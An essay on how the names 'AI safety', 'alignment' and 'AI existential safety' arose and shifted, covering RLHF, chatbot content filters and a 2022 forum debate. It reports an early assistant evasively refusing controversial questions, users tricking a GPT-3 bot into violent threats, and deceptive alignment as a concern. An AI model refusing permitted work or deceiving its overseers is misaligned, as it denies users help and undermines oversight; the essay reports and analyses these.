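# Renaming AI safety: "AI existential safety", "notkilleveryoneism", "superalignment" and the link with censorship

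## How "AI safety" and "alignment" came to cover both extinction and chatbot rules

"AI safety" is a broad name for work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence, from keeping self-driving cars from crashing to keeping some future machine from wiping out humanity. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Engineers at companies that build chatbots also use it to mean training a model to follow instructions and stay within the company's rules. Some of the people who work on the extinction problem decided that outsiders could no longer tell from either term what they did. During the 2020s, they and others tried "AI existential safety", "AI notkilleveryoneism", "superalignment" and, in government, "AI security" as replacements. Their reasons differed, and only some concerned the rules on chatbots.

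An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. A content policy is a company's set of rules on what its chatbot may and may not produce. A refusal is when a model declines a request because it was trained to. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. Someone with the skill can retrain such a model until it refuses little or nothing. People usually call the result an uncensored model, which implies that the refusals were censorship.

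People still disagree about how much "AI safety" should include. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the widest definition, under which research belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. Work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation then counts as much as work on rogue machines. They think many researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but that the same researchers often talk as if the field dealt only with catastrophes caused by future systems. Their description of safety testing shows how wide the official sense has become, since a safety evaluation might check whether a model will produce hate speech or whether it will give instructions for making dangerous chemicals.

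### One training method for both jobs

Developers first train a language model to predict how a text continues, which makes it fluent but doesn't teach it to follow instructions or be polite. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained one such model, GPT-3, to follow instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to various prompts, and the researchers trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer. Finally, the researchers tuned GPT-3 by trial and error so that its answers scored well with the reward model. The same procedure can train a model to do what the user asks or to refuse to explain how to make a bomb, depending on which answers the contractors prefer. Practitioners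 call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they use the word "alignment" in both cases.

Ouyang and colleagues made the double use explicit. They wanted a model to follow users' explicit requests and also their "implicit intentions", which included staying truthful and not being biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. They reported gains on both counts. Their contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, and the tuned models gave about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful. They acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, rather than to broader human values. A refusal therefore reflects some group's preferences, which the user may not share.

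Refusing is also easier to learn than helping. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, a model can probably score well on hostile test prompts just by recognising harmful requests and replying with something like "I can't answer that", which takes much less sophistication than being useful. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), reports that the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions and, after an objectionable query, could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic traced the habit to its own raters, who had rewarded evasion. To fix this, the company trained a model that still declined unethical requests but explained its objections.

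*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both, and finds that pursuing both still creates a conflict inside the reward model. The paper calls this "alignment tension", so "alignment" here covers both helping and declining.

### Krueger's account of the names

David Krueger, a professor of AI, recounts the history of the terms "AI safety" and "alignment" in two essays that were circulating by 9 April 2026. He initiated the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence public warning about extinction released in 2023, and was one of the founding research directors of the British government's AI institute, so he took part in this history and has a stake in how people remember it.

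In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015. He thinks people worried about extinction took up the phrase to make their subject respectable, by widening it to include such things as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which, as quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, describes its subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" by badly designed AI systems in actual use. That description is broad enough to include car crashes, but the claim about motive rests on Krueger's recollection, and he marks it as his own view.

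Krueger thinks the bid for legitimacy partly worked, but that it also diluted the term. At the British institute he worked alongside a second research director, Yarin Gal, who was happy to be known for AI safety but did not describe his work as "AI existential safety". That longer phrase dates from a 2020 research agenda known as ARCHES, and others had popularised it to resist this dilution. For a while people also tried to divide the subject into "short-term" and "long-term" safety. Krueger disliked the division because it assumed extinction was a distant prospect, and because it grouped research on fairness and accountability with research on car crashes, though the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other.

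By his account, "alignment" came into use at about the same time to name the problem that "AI safety" had blurred, which was how to stop a superintelligent system from going rogue and killing everyone in pursuit of goals its makers never intended. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, he wrote that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" and referred more specifically to existential risk.

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger traces the change in the meaning of "alignment" to GPT-3. The model could translate the names of fruit if a user typed a short list of English and French pairs and left the last one blank, but it did not follow plain instructions, even though it had the ability. Training on human feedback made it follow them, so a company could sell it to people who didn't know how to write such prompts. A problem that most AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to their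 work "almost overnight", and they adopted its name, "alignment". They used it to mean getting a language model to do what we want, whereas Krueger and his colleagues had meant getting it to *want* to do what we want. Krueger reports that a researcher recently told him he just did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same man might have said the reverse five years earlier.

Krueger thinks the wider sense of "alignment" gives false comfort. When a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to the company, and nobody can reliably check what a model's goals really are. The word also suggests that today's methods will keep working for systems much smarter than people. This complaint doesn't involve refusals or content rules, which are closer to what he discusses under "safety". He says the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated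 "safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He concedes that early safety work on language models made this easier by taking racial and gender bias as major targets, and he mentions that the episode led to some rebranding as "AI security". He still thinks the damage to the word "safety" is modest and that "alignment" is the more dangerous term.

Jessica Dai has little patience with talk of extinction, but she gives much the same account of the turn toward products as Krueger does. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, her October 2023 essay in The Gradient, argues that alignment work at OpenAI and Anthropic is often product development in disguise. In her view, training on preferences produces a chatbot that *sounds* good, but a model that has learned to avoid racial slurs may still contain the stereotypes behind them. She notes that Meta used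 the same techniques on Llama 2, which it released for download, so the practice and its name reached open models early. Her agreement with Krueger about what happened to the word is more convincing because they disagree about the danger it was meant to describe.

More recent papers contain both uses. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) counts "do no harm" as one dimension of alignment and gives the example of commercial models that refuse to give steps for making a bomb. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which concerns the dangers of many advanced AI agents acting together, describes present-day alignment as relying on the same preference training that shapes chatbots. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes value alignment as turning human preferences into a reward for the model to maximise, and under the same heading discusses the fear that rogue language models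 could kill most of the human population.

### What "alignment" first meant

Krueger says that people invented the term for the hard technical problem at the centre of existential safety. Other records support his account of its origin but offer less support for the idea that it ever had one agreed meaning.

The fullest chronology is a comment under *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a question on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early discussion of AI and extinction took place. It starts with a November 2014 essay in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem". Rob Bensinger picked up the phrase from Russell, Eliezer Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and Paul Christiano was using it by 2016, though he still preferred "AI control" then. A newsletter and a dedicated web forum, both launched in 2018, spread the name further, and Brian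 Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* followed in October 2020. The commenter concludes that nearly every current use of the term, including by the alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, derives at least partly from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The person who asked the question had understood "alignment" as a way to separate extinction from the other ethical and security worries that "AI safety" had come to cover. If that is right, "alignment" was already a response to "AI safety" having become too broad. A college teacher in the same thread preferred "AI safety" because people new to the subject could understand it.

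Yudkowsky himself gave a different reason in *AI alignment* (2015), an encyclopedia-style entry that he revised in January 2017. He complained that "AI safety" made the work sound like an optional extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge. "Alignment" was meant to suggest pointing a rocket in the right direction. He defined the term very broadly, as the whole question of how to develop advanced machine intelligence so that running it has good outcomes in the real world, and he explicitly included debates about how fast an AI's abilities might grow.

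Christiano, who later led alignment work at OpenAI, first used "AI alignment" broadly. *AI alignment topics*, his note on research he wanted to fund, defined it as building systems that "robustly advance human interests", and he directed the money at existential risk in particular. In 2018 he narrowed the definition to what people now call intent alignment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. His usual example of failure was a system trying to fill the future with paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

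The two definitions differ on a system that means well but blunders. Christiano would call it aligned but incompetent, whereas by Yudkowsky's standard the work of alignment is unfinished, because the outcome was bad. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's wording covers anything that improves the outcome, including making the machine better at forecasting, so almost anyone in AI could claim to be working on alignment. Christiano's wording leaves out some dangers that may be just as urgent, such as a well-meaning system that muddles its users' values while trying to help.

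Neither definition mentions extinction, which matters for the later quarrel over chatbots. Intent alignment applies to a translation app as readily as to a superintelligence. When OpenAI's researchers wrote of aligning GPT-3 with what its users intended, in a paper Christiano co-wrote, they used the term in close to his sense. Refusals fit that sense less well. Someone who asks for bomb-making instructions presumably wants them, so a model that refuses is doing what is wanted only if the wishes that count are its developer's. The definition doesn't specify whose wishes count, so following a developer's content policy can qualify as alignment.

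One commenter, in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, thinks "alignment" was never reserved for extinction, but allows that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older phrase "the control problem" was used in the context of existential risk and did not cover things like gender bias. *The problem with the word alignment*, a 2024 essay from the AI Objectives Institute, lists six separate problems that people in the field call "the alignment problem", from preventing an AI takeover to making a system good at tasks as its user or designer specifies them. Krueger's order of events still holds, but his account of product developers blurring a precise term needs some correction, because the term was already loose before they used it.

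### "Safety" on the platforms

Internet companies used the word "safety" for protecting their users well before chatbots. *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, by Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, traces the phrase "trust and safety" to eBay, which announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" in a 1999 press release and in 2002 put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a team to catch fraud. "Trust" meant trust among buyers and sellers and between them and the company, and "safety" meant keeping users of the site safe. The subject has since moved far from auctions, and the journal's priorities include child exploitation, self-harm, terrorism, hate speech, harassment and misinformation.

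Trust and safety work began before it had that name. *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, published by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), traces it to the people who removed comments and blocked spammers on early web pages and in chat rooms. TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* dates the name to between 1999 and 2010. It describes how the job grew with social media, as teams that had mainly removed bad content took on a central role in writing the policies that defined it. Those policies closely resemble the ones chatbot companies now have. The chatbot companies could have taken the word "safety" from the platforms or from AI research, and it is hard to establish which.

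Suspicion of the word "safety" also predates chatbots. The scholars Citron and Waldman recount how American technology companies spent decades resisting legal accountability for abuse on their sites by pointing to their moderation practices and "safety features". Drawing on eBay's internal and public documents, Guarna (2026) argues in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* that the phrase "trust and safety" gave the company a moral justification for central control. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had imagined a community that policed itself. Under Meg Whitman, the company wanted a regulated marketplace, and presenting its vigilance as protection for users let it have one without openly giving up the language of community.

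## The 2022 warning that content filters were damaging extinction-risk work

On 23 September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the LessWrong user Yitz posted an essay titled *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage*. Yitz makes video games, edits Wikipedia and has some background in public and media relations. The essay was also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a site for discussing how to do the most good, where existential risk is a regular subject. LessWrong's index of posts on *Censorship* lists the essay with 149 points from readers' votes and 42 comments.

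The essay was mostly about image generators. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's system for generating pictures from written descriptions, had gone out to a limited group of testers that spring. By September it had over 1.5 million users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the product's web page, lists the content rules under the heading "A focus on safety". The company had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, and it blocked prompts and uploads that might break its policy against violent, adult or political images. A competing open-weight model, Stable Diffusion, had "next to no safety filters", according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022). Anyone who tried both could easily conclude that "safety" meant the restrictions on what OpenAI's product would generate.

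Yitz began with a scenario familiar to users of these products. A company announces a model that will give artists unprecedented freedom. Someone enters a harmless prompt and gets a notice that sensitive results have been left out and that more requests like it may lead to a suspension. The next prompt returns an offensive stereotype anyway. Yitz called this "safety theater", after the "hygiene theater" of the COVID-19 pandemic, which Yitz believed had damaged people's trust in public health institutions. Yitz suspected that the real purpose was to protect the company from liability. Yitz argued that a company that truly believed in the danger wouldn't release the model at all, and that publishing enough detail for others to copy it in effect releases the harmful ability too, only a few months later and with somebody else taking the blame.

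That last step is too hasty, because a company can think it worthwhile to stop casual misuse even when determined people have another route. One LessWrong commenter suggested a motive other than lawsuits. After trolls coaxed racist tweets out of Microsoft's chatbot Tay and newspapers attacked Google over biased models, the commenter said, big companies were terrified of publishing anything that might say something off-colour. Open-source projects had less to lose, so the commenter expected much of the experimentation to move to them.

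### Whether filters are censorship

The essay's first argument against filters was that censorship is bad. Yitz cited the Hays Code, Hollywood's old rules on what films could show, which helped keep anti-Nazi films from being made, and a Chinese image generator that rejected any prompt containing the word "democracy". Yitz also worried that rules against explicit material would most affect queer and feminist work and pictures of war.

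A reader on the EA Forum objected that none of this explained why it was wrong to stop a language model from producing slurs or threats. People on Twitter had recently tricked a GPT-3 bot built to talk about remote work into making violent threats, which the reader considered good evidence that such products needed some restraint. Yitz conceded that the argument rested on history and a rule of thumb, then argued more specifically that software can't measure how toxic a sentence is, so it relies on proxies such as particular words, and people adapt to them. TikTok users had learned to replace filtered words with similar-sounding ones, which left the content no less toxic, while videos about sex education and pandemic preparedness became harder to find. The reader accepted this for platforms where people talk to each other but thought that wrongly blocking a model's output did much less harm,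 and Yitz agreed that this was probably true.

The Astral Codex Ten essay *Moderation Is Different From Censorship* defines moderation as keeping a product pleasant for customers, for instance by sparing them messages they don't want. It defines censorship as a third party stopping a message that the sender wants to send and the receiver wants to receive. Refusing to make a gory picture for a user's private amusement is closer to censorship, although the company is declining to produce the picture rather than intercepting it. A fake photograph of a politician is different, because the people it is meant to fool never asked for it. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that a faked image can harm someone who is neither the user nor the company.

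This first argument shows at most that filters have drawbacks, and it has nothing to do with extinction. The accusation of censorship isn't unique to AI. Trust and safety workers on online platforms were still denying it in 2025, as in Techdirt's *Everyone Hates Trust Safety Everyone Needs Trust Safety This Is A Problem*.

### Whether filters conceal misalignment

The second argument was technical. Yitz used "front-end censorship" to mean that the system denies a user something the model could produce. "Back-end" work changes what the model can do, for example by leaving sexual images out of its training data. A front-end filter leaves the model unchanged. Yitz argued that if some prompt can still make it produce a harmful result, the AI is not aligned, even if the user never sees the result. Such a filter gives people a false sense of safety, and serious faults may go unfixed because nobody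 has access to the unusual cases that would reveal them. Yitz also feared that developers might end up optimising for deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its makers' goals but doesn't.

The worry about missing evidence is more convincing for outsiders than for the developer, which can see what its own filters catch. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 update* reported that its "safety system" had flagged less than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. These figures cover only images that users had managed to make, so they don't show how often the filters rejected harmless prompts, the problem Yitz complained about.

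Commenters on both forums doubted that the filters made anyone think the models were safe. On LessWrong, one pointed out that people working on extinction already assumed that filtering outputs was no solution. A reader on the EA Forum couldn't imagine anyone who thought Stable Diffusion was safe changing their mind after seeing it draw something violent, and thought most users saw a filter as a superficial fix. The same reader added that a major fear in AI safety is that systems will get around their restrictions, so a model that a simple filter can restrain is probably not the one to worry about. These replies are fair about researchers and ordinary users, but they apply less to a regulator or an executive who has to decide whether a company's controls are good enough.

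Yitz's test for alignment also conflicts with his request that people stop confusing content policies with the extinction problem, because the test is itself something like a content policy. Any model that can draw gore fails it, even one that draws gore only on request, which Christiano's definition would count in the model's favour. A narrower version of the argument still holds, which is that a developer who controls a model only by hiding its bad outputs learns nothing about how to control one that could evade the filter.

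Another reply was that teaching a model not to produce something might itself be alignment research. One LessWrong commenter reasoned that if alignment means getting a model to do what people want and avoid certain behaviour, then learning to stop it from producing pornography could yield insights that apply to larger dangers. A second had heard the same argument from a manager on OpenAI's safety team and was unsure whether it was sound or only sounded good. A third answered that researchers could run such experiments without imposing the results on users. The argument that this is alignment research has some force for refusals that developers train into a model, since the same training method makes models follow instructions, but much less for a separate list of forbidden words, which doesn't change the model.

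### The damage to extinction-risk work

The third argument is the most relevant to the later renaming. Yitz wrote that when companies present content filters as "AI safety", or just as a way to reduce bias, they badly hurt the standing of people who want to prevent extinction. Many people saw OpenAI as the leading representative of AI safety. Yitz thought the public knew it in that role for releasing the text model GPT-2 in stages, which it didn't do with the more capable GPT-3, and for banning users from generating or editing photorealistic faces with DALL-E. Whether or not these were good measures, somebody had marketed them as "AI safety" and "minimizing risk".

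OpenAI's own documents support the point about wording. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* lists "minimizing the risk" of deceptive images among its safety steps, which the company did by rejecting uploads that contained realistic faces. OpenAI was already relaxing its rules on faces. In June it had let testers generate and share realistic faces of people who don't exist, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* describes. Three days before the essay appeared, Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) reported that users could now upload and edit faces too, because OpenAI had built new ways to detect misuse. Yitz's main example was therefore partly out of date when the essay appeared, though a product rule that is labelled "safety" and lasts a few months arguably illustrates the complaint well.

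The evidence that this had damaged anyone's reputation was much weaker. It consisted of a few tweets from Yitz's own timeline, chosen "more-or-less randomly" from searches for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". From these Yitz concluded that the more companies presented censorship as safety, the more people dismissed the whole field. Yitz was especially worried about losing open-source developers who might otherwise have collaborated, and thought that some people now had a motive to work against the field. Tweets found this way don't show how many people were annoyed, whether filters caused their opinion, or whether they would otherwise have cared about extinction. Some people complaining about "AI ethics" may never have heard of extinction-risk research.

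Several LessWrong readers objected that the tweets were weak evidence. One noted that none had as many as a thousand likes, and another claimed to be able to find two opposing tweets for each one quoted. Others thought the tweets were still worth considering. One argued that the first data point is the most informative and that Twitter was at least closer to public opinion than LessWrong was. Another compared the tweets to a barometer, which can predict a storm even if you don't care how it works. That defence would be stronger if someone had checked these tweets against a wider survey of opinion, but nobody in the exchange offered one.

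A more hostile reader thought worrying about Twitter was beneath the forum, but also made the stronger objection that LessWrong hadn't released a product or put "AI ethics" in a press release, and that most of its users weren't the engineers who had. Yitz had written that the problem was "partially our fault". Forum readers could choose what to call their own work, but they had little power over how OpenAI used the word "safety".

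Another commenter asked who would be confused. Such people would have to matter at some point, understand both kinds of safety work, dislike one, sympathise with the other and still conflate the two. That group is probably tiny, since anyone who understands both is unlikely to mix them up. Yitz was thinking of politicians and business leaders, who might not know either kind in detail and would avoid a field with a reputation for partisan, paternalistic censorship.

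A supporter of the essay argued on the EA Forum that research on extinction should keep its distance from research on offensive images. The supporter guessed that tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of centrists, conservatives and libertarians distrusted censorship by big technology companies because they thought it favoured the left, and said these people could easily mistake AI safety for a project to automate that censorship. Yitz agreed that the two kinds of research were mismatched but disagreed about the party politics, because people on the left were just as frustrated when filters removed sex education or queer topics. The supporter accepted this and explained that the comment had dramatised one side of an American argument. Krueger's later complaint that political opponents had conflated "safety" with "wokeness" suggests that the supporter's worry had some basis.

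A separate name can only reduce distrust that comes from confusion, and one exchange on LessWrong suggested that some distrust has other causes. A commenter thought people were angry about filters because they were paternalistic and imposed without consent. Odd priorities made this worse, since the image generator Midjourney readily produced gore but blocked nudes like Botticelli's Venus. Another commenter replied that LessWrong had its own history of paternalism, citing unfriendly descriptions of Bostrom's writing on mass surveillance and Yudkowsky's "pivotal act", a single drastic step, taken with powerful AI, that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Even a person who understands the difference between filtering content and preventing extinction may resent being told what pictures to make and what AI to build.

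### Hiding the filter or changing the word

Yitz called the essay's proposals tentative and based mostly on intuition. Yitz argued that companies should filter as little as they ethically could. If they were filtering to limit liability, they should say so, because "we'll get sued" offends people less than "we know what's best for you". People in the field should talk to journalists, who otherwise rely on corporate press releases. If a company had to block something, it should preferably do so on the back end, because leaving sexual pictures out of the training data feels less oppressive than banning words.

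The hostile LessWrong reader called this last suggestion tactical advice on getting censorship past people without their noticing, and thought it unethical. The reader argued that companies should make their censorship blatant, so that users could trust them not to be hiding any. The charge is a little unfair, since Yitz had also asked companies to be open about their motives, but Yitz did recommend back-end work partly because people would mind it less. Back-end work also has side effects that users can't easily see, whereas users who run into a refusal at least know that something is missing. When OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data, it removed a disproportionate number of images of women. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, the frequency of the word "woman" shifted by 14% and that of "man" by 6%, until the company gave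 the remaining images of women more weight and brought both shifts down to about 1%. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that for the next version the company loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent imagery and used narrower ones, partly to reduce this bias.

Yitz proposed using specialised terms for different kinds of safety work, such as reducing bias and reducing existential risk, but left open whether to coin new terms or use existing ones. A LessWrong commenter who had recently learned what "safety" meant on platforms like YouTube agreed that it made sense to stop using the word alone to mean preventing extinction. Another proposed "security", more than two years before the British government adopted it, because it sounded more prestigious and security researchers' methods seemed more relevant. Someone objected that boat security keeps thieves away while boat safety keeps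 people from falling overboard, and that AI alignment was more like boat safety. The reply was that with advanced AI "the boat is thinking!", so the danger comes from a built-in adversary rather than something like a wet deck or a stormy sea.

By late 2022, people on these forums had made the complaint and proposed renaming as the remedy, with little evidence of how many outsiders were confused or whether a new word would help them. One suitable term, "AI existential safety", was already available from the ARCHES agenda, which Andrew Critch wrote with Krueger. On the EA Forum page *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, Critch recommends using the term explicitly, as the name of a cause that people can understand and support without belonging to any particular movement.

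## "AI existential safety": the descriptive name

"AI existential safety" is the most literal of the new names, meaning keeping AI from ending humanity's existence. It goes back to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report released at the end of May 2020 by Andrew Critch, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Critch and Krueger (2020) examined how each of twenty-nine areas of AI research might help prevent human extinction and how it might backfire.

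Critch and Krueger chose to focus on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because people can agree fairly easily on what extinction is and that they don't want it. They left out futures in which humanity survives but stagnates or goes badly wrong. Nick Bostrom, who largely introduced the term "existential risk", counts those as well, but Critch and Krueger thought few readers would expect the word "existential" to cover them.

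Critch's follow-up post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, broadens the term to mean preventing any risk from AI that matters morally at least as much as human extinction. He calls this "a bit more general" than the definition in ARCHES. He expected the name to last because anyone who asks what it has to do with existence gets an obvious answer. The two definitions may differ on whether a permanent totalitarian regime counts, but both exclude harms like a car crash or a rude chatbot.

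### Too broad, and a euphemism

Critch and Krueger write that the term "AI safety" should cover research on any safety issue that arises from using AI, "whether the application or its impact is small or large in scope". When they compare their agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which doesn't directly discuss extinction, they accept its point that researchers can discuss accidents productively without bringing in extreme scenarios. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defended much the same broad use of the term five years later. If "AI safety" covers all of this work, researchers who mean extinction need a separate term.

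Critch was blunter later in 2020 in *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. He said that around 2015 and 2016 it became normal for researchers to talk about AI safety, and people worried about extinction started using the phrase as a euphemism. He wasn't sure this had been a mistake, because before 2018 computer scientists found it hard to discuss any bad outcome of their work. But by 2020 the euphemism had led people to say things like "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety", which he had heard many times. He asked what would count as AI safety if stopping an AI from crashing a car didn't.

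To show the difference, Critch suggested reading *Concrete Problems* while pretending to think existential risk is ridiculous. The paper still makes perfect sense, because you can take it to be about robots that knock over vases. Critch considered this a strength, since people could agree with the paper whatever they thought about extinction. The exercise doesn't work on ARCHES, which he had written so that readers could never lose sight of existential risk for long.

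Critch recommended "AI existential safety" in the EA Forum comment as a name for a cause that anyone could support. He said he had avoided "AI safety" and other "euphemistic / dog-whistley terms". A dog whistle is a phrase that insiders understand differently from everyone else. He was criticising his own side for saying "safety" to outsiders when they were talking about extinction.

By then, Critch could be more open. He guessed that at least 30% of the researchers he met at a big machine-learning conference would acknowledge the risk in some form, compared with roughly none six years earlier. That figure included people who merely said that things were getting crazy, and people who thought machines were bound to replace humanity and saw no point in resisting. He also warned that he was hearing only from people polite enough to talk to him about it. His guess is a weak estimate of how many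 researchers were worried, but it helps explain why he thought the euphemism was no longer needed.

None of these reasons concerns chatbots refusing requests. ARCHES came out more than two years before ChatGPT, and before OpenAI had published its work on training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Critch and Krueger did fear that arguments about existential safety could become tied to political ideologies, as arguments about climate change had, and that false alarms or an association with science fiction could make people stop listening. They had no technical research to suggest for preventing this, and thought social scientists might be more useful.

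### Why "alignment" would not do either

By 2020 many people already used "alignment" to mean the extinction problem. Critch and Krueger describe alignment as getting an AI system to behave according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. This is reasonably clear with one person and one machine. With many of each, it's hard to say what "aligned" would mean, because people want different things. Critch told his interviewer that some people would accept a 1% chance of dying in return for twice the lifespan, while others would find the idea frightening.

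So they organised the report around "delegation", which means that people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They sort the cases by the number of people and systems, from "single/single" to "multi/multi", and place most existing alignment research in the "single/single" group. They also predict that "single/single" cases would quickly become "multi/multi", because once someone has a powerful system that does what its owner wants, other people will demand a share in controlling it and competitors will copy it.

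The report's other new term is "prepotent AI". A technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. It doesn't need to be smarter than people in general, just as a virus can kill a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Critch and Krueger think that most changes on this scale would be fatal to humans unless someone took great care to prevent that, because humans need breathable air and digestible food, while machines already operate under the ocean and on Mars.

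One of their scenarios involves companies that run themselves. Idealistic founders might set up a few in finance or manufacturing to make those industries more efficient. If similar companies took over mining and forestry, they could all eventually trade with one another and expand without human workers or customers, and people would have nothing left to bargain with. The waste from such an economy could make the planet unliveable. This could happen without anyone building a machine that disobeys. In the interview, Critch compared it to pollution from cars, where each driver gets to work on time and everyone shares the damage.

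The distinction between existential safety and alignment matters less if governments could handle such conflicts in time once everyone had an obedient machine. Critch and Krueger give evidence on both sides. In 1987, countries agreed to stop producing the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But in May 2010, competing firms' trading programs set off a stock market "flash crash" that none of the firms had planned. Critch and Krueger don't decide which example is the better guide, and they recommend preparing for the worse one.

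Critch's second reason was financial. He expected companies to work hard on single/single alignment because nobody will buy a product that doesn't do what the customer wants. He even called the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict which films people would like, an alignment problem. Preventing disasters that are no particular company's fault is hard and unprofitable, so he expected it to remain neglected.

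His follow-up post shows how far this took him from the alignment research of the time. He rated ten research areas for their helpfulness to existential safety, and described the ratings as entirely subjective. Preference learning, which includes training a reward model on human feedback, got 1 out of 10, while fairness in machine learning got 6 and accountability got 8. He valued the last two partly because they showed that companies could meet society's demands about how AI should behave, which would make it harder for them to dismiss later demands as impossible.

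The method that chatbot companies later used for both helpfulness and refusals therefore came joint last on Critch's list, while work on biased algorithms did quite well. People annoyed by content filters wanted a different division. Yitz's supporter on the EA Forum thought extinction research should keep its distance from research on offensive images. Critch had told people worried about extinction not to get angry with colleagues who studied unfair lending, because both groups faced the same habit of mentioning only the benefits of new technology. He meant the term "AI existential safety" to make clear which danger he was talking about, and he still wanted the people who studied other dangers as allies.

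By Krueger's account, "alignment" changed its meaning soon after companies began training chatbots. Critch had thought this relatively unlikely to happen as the term became more popular. His own definition may have made the change easier, since getting an AI to do what "a human person or institution wants it to do" is a fair description of much of what the companies were selling.

Krueger returned to the distinction in 2023 with *A note on terminology*, which he posted on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. He complained that people there used "alignment" and "existential safety" interchangeably, and gave four reasons to keep them apart. First, making AI somewhat better aligned might mainly increase demand for it, even if perfect alignment would help a great deal. Second, even perfect alignment might not be enough. He wrote that if everyone woke up a million times smarter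 tomorrow, "the world might end by noon". Third, people can also reduce the risk through governance. Fourth, they can reduce it through technical work other than alignment, such as methods for checking what a system's values are.

The first of these is the most awkward for AI companies, because it implies that a real improvement in alignment could make the world less safe by making AI easier to sell. Critch had made the same argument about profit three years earlier, before the products existed.

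### Who took the name up

*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post from October 2020, responded to Critch's interview by urging people in the field to adopt his terms. The blogger admitted to having confused safety with existential safety, and to having assumed without much thought that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe. The blogger couldn't remember seeing anyone on the Alignment Forum question that assumption.

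In the same year, a LessWrong reader cited ARCHES and suggested putting "AI existential safety" in the title of a series of essays on the dangers of AI. The reader also passed on someone else's objection that no field has a three-word name. The essayist preferred "AGI safety", after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He argued that with a system that powerful, existential safety is the kind people should worry about by default. He also thought that putting "extinction" in the title would use up "weirdness points" because even people in the field seldom used the word, which is close to the reasoning that had produced the euphemism.

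The name worked better when someone had to decide which research qualified. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and technical research that could help make that risk extremely small. Studying a model's internals counts to the extent that it helps people judge whether the model might behave catastrophically in new situations. Work on giving AI systems objectives that don't reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources also counts, as does a critic's argument that the existing list of problems is misguided.

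Preventing collisions between self-driving cars doesn't count by itself, and neither does stopping software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race, or making AI more capable in general. But the definition allows any of these if they are part of "a coherent plan" for applying the work to existential risk. The institute doesn't mention chatbot refusals, which presumably wouldn't count by themselves either. Someone could still argue for including them on the grounds that teaching a model to refuse might be alignment research, as some of Yitz's readers did. Whoever applies the definition has to judge whether the plan is coherent or an excuse.

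The institute has also used the name for its community of researchers and its fellowships. Its AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, includes "existential safety" as one heading, consistent with Critch's view that existential safety should be treated as a part of AI safety.

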